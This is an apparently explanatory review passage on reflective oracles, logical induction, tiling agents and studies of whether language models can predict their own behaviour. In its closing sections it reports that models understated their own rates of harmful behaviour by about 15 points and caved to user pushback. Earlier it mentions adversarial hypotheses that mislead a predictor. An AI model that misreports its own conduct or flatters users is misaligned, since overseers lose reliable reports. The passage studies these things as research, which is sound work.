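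D flips no coins and never consults the oracle, so it always gives the same output. The oracle must therefore answer the question about D with certainty, and an estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell a probability of 0 from a probability of 1. If the oracle always answers 1, D outputs 0, and if it always answers 0, D outputs 1. The oracle is wrong either way, so no program can calculate its answers.

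The earlier proof by Leike and colleagues that a limit-computable reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem uses a similar program.

### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues also prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all questions in a fixed order and searches for larger and larger tables of answers.

A table at level k, called a *partial oracle*, covers the first k questions. For each question, it gives the probability of answering 1 as a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. Level 1 allows 0, 1/2 and 1, and level 2 also allows 1/4 and 3/4.

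To test a table, the algorithm follows each machine in the first k questions for k steps, through every possible result of its coin flips and oracle calls. The correct probabilities may lie between the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so the test allows for rounding. If the table gives a question the probability a, an oracle call with that question returns 1 with probability a − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and 0 with probability 1 − a − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, where negative numbers count as zero. With the remaining probability, the machine stops without an output, as it always does if the question isn't in the table.

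The table passes if it meets two conditions for every question about a machine M and a threshold p. If M outputs 1 with probability above p in the test, the table's entry must be 1. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the entry must be 0.

A true reflective oracle always passes the test when its answers are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/2ᵏ. Rounding moves each answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so no machine outputs 0 or 1 more often in the test than it really does. The test therefore never requires an answer that the true oracle doesn't give.

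A table at level k + 1 *extends* one at level k if it changes none of the old answers by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The algorithm picks a table that passes at level 1, then an extension that passes at level 2, and so on. If no extension passes, it backtracks to the previous level and tries another table there.

### The first two levels of an example

Let M be the contradictory machine that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose this query is first on the list, and the second is the same query with threshold 1/4. M takes one step to query and one to output.

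At level 1, M can run for only one step, so it outputs nothing and all three possible answers pass. Suppose the algorithm picks 0. At level 2, M can run long enough to finish, and the allowance for rounding is 1/8. The table shows the result of each possible answer to the first question.

| Probability of answering 1 | M outputs 1 | M outputs 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 0 | Fails, because the answer should be 1 |
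| 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | Fails, because the answer should be 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | Passes |
| 3/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | Fails, because the answer should be 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7/8 | Fails, because the answer should be 0 |

From 0, the answer can move only to 0 or 1/4 at level 2, and both fail, so the algorithm backtracks and tries 1/2 at level 1. From there the answer can move to 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and only 1/2 passes. M then outputs 1 with probability 3/8 in the test, which is above 1/4, so the answer to the second question must be 1. The table with answers 1/2 and 1 is the only one of the 25 at level 2 that passes, and both answers are exactly right.

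### Why each level settles

The rounded versions of a true reflective oracle pass at every level, and each one extends the one before, so the algorithm always has some path that never ends. Each level has finitely many tables, and Wyeth and colleagues note that the algorithm never has to return to a table once it has explored all its extensions. Its choice at each level therefore changes only finitely often.

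Once the choice at level k is final, all later changes to any one of its answers add up to at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + … = 1/2ᵏ, so the answers converge. Their limits form a reflective oracle because, if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the tests eventually become long and precise enough to detect it, and the answer must be 1 from then on. The same reasoning applies when the answer should be 0.

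But no program can calculate how long to wait for each level to settle. If one could, we could wait that long and know the first k answers to within 1/2ᵏ, for any k. We could then compute a reflective oracle, which is impossible. Until a level settles, the algorithm may be using a table that it will abandon much later. The number of tables also grows quickly, from 25 at level 2 to about 10³⁰ at level 10.

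In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to machines with more than two possible outputs. Their additional tests ensure that, for each output, the answers switch from yes to no at a single threshold, and that these thresholds add up to 1. The waiting time remains impossible to calculate.

### Between computable and limit-computable

A limit-computable reflective oracle determines a class of probability distributions over sequences, namely all those that machines can compute with it. Wyeth and colleagues show that this class includes every computable distribution and that all its members have limit-computable conditional probabilities.

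The class also includes distributions that aren't computable, such as the mixture Q used by the learning agents. For each member of the class, Q gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. No computable distribution can do this. For any computable distribution, a program can keep choosing a next symbol to which the distribution gives a probability of at most 60%. After 100 symbols, the distribution gives the resulting sequence a probability below 10⁻²², but the sequence is computable, so another member of the class gives it probability 1.

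However, the class leaves out some limit-computable distributions. One example is the sequence whose n-th symbol is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. It is limit-computable, because we can guess 0 until the program halts and 1 from then on. But a machine that produced this sequence with the oracle would solve the halting problem.

Leike and colleagues conclude that when players know each other's programs, every computable game has a limit-computable Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players would also respond optimally after moves that never occur.

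### Oracles that no program can approximate

Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. For each number n, let Tₙ be a machine that stores n and runs forever. Since Tₙ has no output, the oracle may answer the question about Tₙ and the threshold 1/2 in any way. Wyeth and colleagues show that for every choice of these answers across all n, some reflective oracle gives them. There are uncountably many such choices but only countably many programs that could approximate an oracle, so most of the resulting oracles are not limit-computable.

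We could even choose the answer about Tₙ to be yes exactly when the n-th program halts. A machine with this oracle could then solve the halting problem by asking about Tₙ. So the result that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem applies to limit-computable ones and to any method that has to work with every reflective oracle, but not to every individual reflective oracle. The answers about Tₙ are limit-computable here, so some of the oracle's other answers must be ones that no program can approximate.

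Every reflective oracle lets machines compute all the computable distributions. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distributions are computable with every reflective oracle.

### Optimal policies in general environments

Leike and colleagues contrast their limit-computable policies with optimal policies for arbitrary semicomputable environments, where a program can only approximate the probabilities from below. Earlier results showed that optimal policies for such environments are in general not limit-computable.

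Ties are one obstacle. If a program's estimates of the values of two actions both converge to 0.5, the first action may look better at step 1,000, the second at step 1,001, and so on forever. The program's choice then never settles, even though both actions are optimal. An agent that accepts any action within some margin of the best can avoid this by switching only when another action looks better by at least half that margin.

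An agent with a limit-computable reflective oracle doesn't need a margin. When two actions are tied, the oracle answers at random with fixed odds, and the search converges to those odds. The resulting policy is limit-computable, though it may choose actions at random.

### A finite set of questions

If we need only a finite set of answers, we can skip the search and find a Nash equilibrium of the game, described earlier, that Fallenstein and colleagues construct from the questions. For n questions about machines that ask only these questions, at most B times each, the game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each: one main player for each question, B copies of each main player, and one controller for each copy.

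The copies stand for separate calls to the oracle, so each must play 1 independently, with the same probability as its main player. A copy gets a payoff of 1 if it plays the same action as its controller, and 0 otherwise. The controller gets a payoff of 1 if it plays the same action as the main player and the copy plays the other action, and 0 otherwise.

The main player plays 1 with probability q, and the copy plays 1 with probability p. The controller expects p(1 − q) from playing 0 and q(1 − p) from playing 1. If p were greater than q, the controller would always play 0, and so would the copy. That would make p equal to 0, so it could not be greater than q. Similarly, p can't be less than q, so the two are equal.

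Ten questions with at most three calls each therefore require 70 players. Even a single question can force the oracle to answer 1 with an irrational probability. Suppose a machine asks twice whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². As with the contradictory machine, this probability must be exactly 1/2, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The corresponding game has five players.

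Because equilibria can involve irrational probabilities, algorithms usually compute approximate equilibria. In the 2000s, complexity theorists proved that this task is complete for the problem class PPAD, which also includes approximating the fixed points guaranteed by Brouwer's theorem. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Complexity theorists generally expect that no such algorithm exists.

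Correct oracle answers about the causal agents' machines give a Nash equilibrium of the game those agents play. A fast general method for finding these answers would therefore also find equilibria quickly, so we can't avoid the difficulty of finding equilibria by computing the answers directly.

### How long a logical inductor takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They say the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, and elsewhere call it "abysmal". If the traders bet on 20 sentences one day and prices in whole cents were precise enough, there would be about 10⁴⁰ sets of prices to try. The algorithm might have to check each set against about a million combinations of truth values. The required precision also increases, because the gain that the algorithm allows the combined trader halves every day.

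No logical inductor can calculate its prices for day n in time polynomial in n. If one could, a trader could do the same calculation for the paradoxical sentence "My price today is below 50 cents". The trader would know whether the sentence was true before placing its order, so it could buy or sell one share for a profit of at least 50 cents. This order would satisfy the continuity requirement because the number of shares is fixed. The trader would exploit the market by repeating such bets, waiting for each to settle before making the next.

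### No computable bound on the wait

Nor can any program calculate how long to wait for accurate prices. Suppose one could take any sentence φ and any margin ε, and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a margin ε and a day after the one the program returns on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

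If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its price converges to a number below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do. So for any computable waiting time, some theorem's price is still too low when that time has passed.

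The standard algorithm limits its total losses from mistakes. As calculated earlier, the 20th trader with a budget of $10 can gain at most about $3.2 billion, so it can buy at most about 32 billion shares in theorems at a discount of 10 cents or more. But this limit doesn't determine when the trader buys them, and it may have to wait a very long time for proofs between purchases.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time needed to calculate each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

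### Any finite stretch of prices can be worthless

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under finite perturbations*. If a trader exploits the changed market, a second trader can exploit the original by storing the changed prices, making no trades on the days with changed prices, and copying the first trader's trades on all other days. This works because the first trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on the skipped days.

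A logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 and its negation at $1 for the first billion days without violating the logical induction criterion or any theorem that follows from it. Nor would a billion days of excellent prices show that a market is a logical inductor, because its prices could be bad on every later day.

Someone who needs good prices by a particular day therefore has to rely on the details of the particular algorithm. The standard algorithm helps little, because it gives a price of zero to any sentence that no trader's strategy mentions that day. The k-th trader joins on day k, so if the first thousand traders on the list never trade, every price is zero for the first thousand days.

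### Versions with limited resources

We can reduce the computation a logical inductor needs by admitting fewer traders, such as only those that need at most n² steps on day n. The same construction works for this shorter list, but the market is guaranteed to learn only those patterns that these traders can exploit. The algorithm still has to find an approximate fixed point every day, which is the same general kind of problem as finding an approximate equilibrium.

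The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use for boundedly rational agents needs no fixed point, so it avoids the computation required to find one. But it estimates only the reward of the option the agent chooses, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence.

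## Do these results bear on practical systems

No practical system can contain a reflective oracle, because no program computes one, and the known algorithm for a logical inductor is far too slow to use. The theory can therefore help with practical systems only if real agents resemble the idealised ones closely enough to share their strengths or failures. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

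### One oracle for everyone

The results about several agents require all of them to consult the same reflective oracle. In the earlier example, both drivers choose left under one reflective oracle and right under another. If the first driver consults the first oracle and the second driver consults the other, they choose different sides and collide. Both oracles meet the definition, because a reflective oracle's answers only have to be correct about machines that use it. Matching pennies doesn't have this problem, since under every reflective oracle both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

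Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players, such as people. Still, they think something like an oracle is "at least distantly plausible" for humans. People have roughly similar computing power, and any chain of "I think that you think" has to stop somewhere, so an oracle is one possible model of how it stops. Giving each player a separate oracle would not easily solve the problem, because the oracles would have to answer questions about one another consistently.

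The assumption of a shared oracle is more reasonable inside a single agent. An agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI, can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't need to contain an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold as long as the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which include every computable environment. The hypotheses may not include a world with a second agent that uses a different oracle, though. Wyeth and colleagues also speculate that members of a common culture, or the parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle.

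Meulemans and colleagues describe the shared oracle as "precomputed consistency" because the problem of mutual prediction is solved before the agents start. As a practical substitute, they suggest a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network predicts without simulating any agent, so it can't fall into an infinite loop. If its predictions are poor, it can reason explicitly through a few levels of "I think that you think", which adds computation but no new information. However, its predictions aren't guaranteed to remain correct after the agents act on them, as an oracle's are by definition. They leave open how agents could predict one another consistently without a precomputed solution.

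### Guarantees without a deadline

The theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee how good prices will be on any particular day, and an inductor's prices can be useless for the first billion days. A practical system has to act by some particular day, so we can't use the theorems to show that its prices will be reliable by then.

Demski and colleagues accept much of this. They write that theorems of the kind they study "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice, and that they begin with abstract rationality because it is the easiest place to start. They hope to make the theorems more realistic step by step.

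The negative results offer a better reply. Theorems about success in the limit are weak evidence about a system with a deadline. But if an agent can keep taking the $5 forever despite having unlimited time to think, a deadline isn't the cause, and more computing power alone won't fix the problem. A particular finite system may still avoid this failure, since good starting estimates might lead it to take the $10 on the first day.

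### Worst cases

Nobody would deliberately put anything like the wealthy trader from the five-and-ten problem in a learning system, and training might never produce one. The example also seems not to work for the standard logical induction algorithm when the payoff is easy to prove.

In the discussion below Garrabrant's post, the researcher who defended studying such cases had superintelligent agents in mind. Part of his reason was the "malignancy of the universal prior", the concern that a Solomonoff-style predictor gives some weight to hypotheses containing intelligent agents, who might predict well for a long time to mislead it when it matters. Planning for an adversary would be sensible against such a hypothesis. But this argument is again about an idealised predictor, and it doesn't show that trained networks contain anything similar.

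Garrabrant says that situations like his hidden-bit problem come up all the time. For example, someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to say whether they know one, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do know one. He adds that poker is all about this.

An agent can also get stuck without a wealthy trader, if it has a low estimate that it never tests. Meulemans and colleagues warn that agents with a single set of beliefs about themselves and the world may be especially prone to this, because such an agent can treat its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They also prove that an agent with a Solomonoff prior that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best policy, even though its prior includes the truth. This proof, too, is for a worst case, since they choose both the environment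 and the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple.

### What the black box hides

One reader praised the conditional-oracle proposal but was sceptical in general of decision theories that depend on a black box. The same worry applies to ordinary reflective oracles. Much of the difficulty in game theory is explaining how players come to have correct expectations of each other, but a reflective oracle supplies those expectations and also determines which equilibrium they play.

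In the oracle's defence, its definition is explicit and a program can approximate one, though the size of the error is unknown. Wyeth and colleagues say they use computability theory only as a way to think about an old question in game theory. Earlier impossibility theorems had cast doubt on whether rational players could hold accurate beliefs about one another in a rich class of strategies. The oracle shows that they can, but the critics are right that the construction does not explain how players would come to hold those beliefs without an oracle. This criticism applies less to logical induction, because its algorithm explicitly sets the prices.

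### Trust between an agent and its successors

Demski and colleagues offer the most developed case for applying this kind of theory to safety. They study which properties *tile*, meaning that an agent with the property has no wish to change it in its later selves. They see four uses for such results:

- An AI system that can modify itself should keep its safety properties.
- A decision theory that recommends replacing itself is in some sense inconsistent, as causal decision theory is in Newcomb's problem.
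- People need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions.
- An AI system should be content to let people correct it or shut it down.

Earlier work on tiling used agents that had to prove their actions were good, which made Löb's theorem a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this.

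A simple theorem about self-modification concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The two policies have equal value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

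The paper presents this as unsatisfying because one calculation makes all the decisions, leaving no later self to trust. A realistic agent has to trust successors whose choices it can't foresee. The main theorem therefore covers an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only the rule by which it will choose the others. The theorem also relies on the strong assumptions described earlier and allows each self-modification to change only one response.

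Logical induction could give such an agent more realistic beliefs, but it is hard to apply because the agent's policy must specify an action for each possible state of its beliefs. A sentence describing the current state would have to list all of today's prices. It would be far longer than any sentence the market has priced so far, so the agent has no probability for it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified logical induction to extend its probabilities to these long sentences.

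The agent must also know when to disregard its poor early beliefs. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. The stakes are $10 and $100 as before, and Omega asks for the money on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, the agent should learn from them and pay as long as it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. They want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but it is not yet clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They conjecture that a few further conditions would give theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

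### How MIRI and a funder judged the research

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reports that MIRI began focusing in 2013 on Agent Foundations, the programme that produced both reflective oracles and logical induction. Between 2017 and 2020, the institute moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment work. MIRI (2024) reports that it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

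In January 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top priority. Its chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That summer Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team. *Understanding Trust* appeared the following March. MIRI's judgement is striking because it had backed the research for longest, but the reason it gave was lack of time, so the mathematics could still be sound and even relevant.

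Outside assessments are few and old. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy found the work especially difficult to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one external and two internal reviews of a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on formal systems that reason about themselves.

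A year later the funder renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had earlier been unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach relative to other research on AI safety, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The larger grant shows that it became more willing to fund the institute, but because the grant was for general support, it does not show how the funder judged any particular theorem.

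### Foundation models as embedded agents

Meulemans and colleagues make the boldest claim of practical relevance, which concerns foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data, such as language models). A language model that works as an agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, as tokens in one sequence. The mixture over universes likewise predicts both for an embedded Bayesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues also compare their agents' planning to MuZero, a family of game-playing systems that learn a model of the game and use it to look a few moves ahead.

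The resemblance is real, but it covers only part of the theory:

| What the theory assumes | What foundation models do |
|---|---|
| One model predicts the agent's actions and its percepts | The same, if the training sequences contain both |
| The agent updates by Bayes' rule on one unbroken history | Gradient descent adjusts the network on batches of separate episodes, and the model also adapts to its current context |
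| The agent plans with its predictions of the future | Reward training usually reinforces what worked in the past, though some systems also plan or reason in text |
| The prior includes the true universe, with the agent in it | Probably not |
| All agents share one oracle or one prior | No, though many agents run on the same base model |

The second and third rows matter because the other agents are learning too. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using past data, from when the other agents behaved differently. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point for this training, instead of having the agent predict how the others will change. Some theoretical work suggests that gradient descent can approximate Bayesian inference, but training a network to do this reliably in a changing world remains an open problem.

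The fourth row shows the most serious gap, because the convergence theorems depend on a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lack one, and they don't know whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse. Their theorems also cover only particular ways of planning and would have to be extended to cover an agent that decides by reasoning in text.

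The gap in the last row may be smaller for copies of one model. If many deployed agents run on the same base model, they will behave similarly and could in principle know why. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such agents might coordinate with little communication by reasoning that similar agents behave similarly.

### Can language models predict themselves?

A language model's probabilities for its own next token are automatically right, because the model draws the token from those same probabilities. It is harder for the model to predict what it would do later or in another situation. Researchers usually test this by asking the model what it would do.

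*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. On the positive side, Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

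Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in a different test, which compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the study covered 21 models and traced the agreement between answers and probabilities to general similarity between models. A model predicts similar models better, and it is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, without any explicit awareness of how they process information.

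Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning them for self-prediction. In one task, a model had to name a specified word, among the first ten, of the answer it would give to a prompt, without reasoning in text first. The models compared scored between 38% and 60%. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The comparison was with other models in general, so Song and colleagues' similarity explanation could still account for some of the advantage.

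Accurate self-reports may also come from clues in the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. In one comparison, Llama 3 70B chose the right label out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the representations of two names from the input, before the model had processed them, reached 50%. Singh and colleagues also note that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with a model simulating its own response, which they don't count as introspection in the strong sense. This distinction doesn't matter for the theory of embedded agents, which requires accurate self-predictions regardless of how the agent arrives at them.

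### A test of what models say they would do

The largest of these studies, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), had less encouraging results. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They tested nine models from six laboratories, including three models tested both with and without reasoning, and asked each to predict its own rates under different conditions. The table shows the correlation between various predictions and the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

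| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
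| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.27 between models' answers and their own behaviour, and 0.25 between their answers and other models' behaviour. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Asking about the model itself did clearly lower the rates it gave on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, by about 15 percentage points compared with asking about a generic agent.

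This is consistent with the positive results because the tasks differ. Binder et al. and Naphade et al. mostly asked about a response to one prompt, which a model might work out by starting to compute it. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations, and suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate.

This evidence counts against assuming that a model predicts itself well just because one network predicts both actions and observations. It does not refute any theorem about embedded agents. The theorems cover agents whose hypotheses include the truth about themselves, and these models apparently did not meet that condition when answering questions in words.

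The high correlation with other models' behaviour is more favourable to the approach of Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. But the similarity varies a lot across tests. The share of reliably measurable variation that was specific to one model ranged from about 4% in a test of capability to about 97% in tests of how agents follow policies. Similar behaviour also doesn't show that a model uses its own choice as evidence of what another will do.

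Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A reflective oracle is defined so that its answers stay correct when machines use them, but a single round of training doesn't guarantee this for a model's predictions. More rounds might make the predictions match the behaviour, but repeated correction can also move away from a fixed point, as the example of the self-controlled motor showed.

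The study had to leave out cases in which a model's behaviour hardly varied, since there was nothing to correlate. Several frontier models were excluded from some of the agentic evaluations for this reason, because they almost never misbehaved. In these cases misbehaviour is an untaken action, which is where the theory predicts the most trouble. A model could be right that it will never do something and still be badly wrong about what would happen if it did, and none of these experiments tested that.
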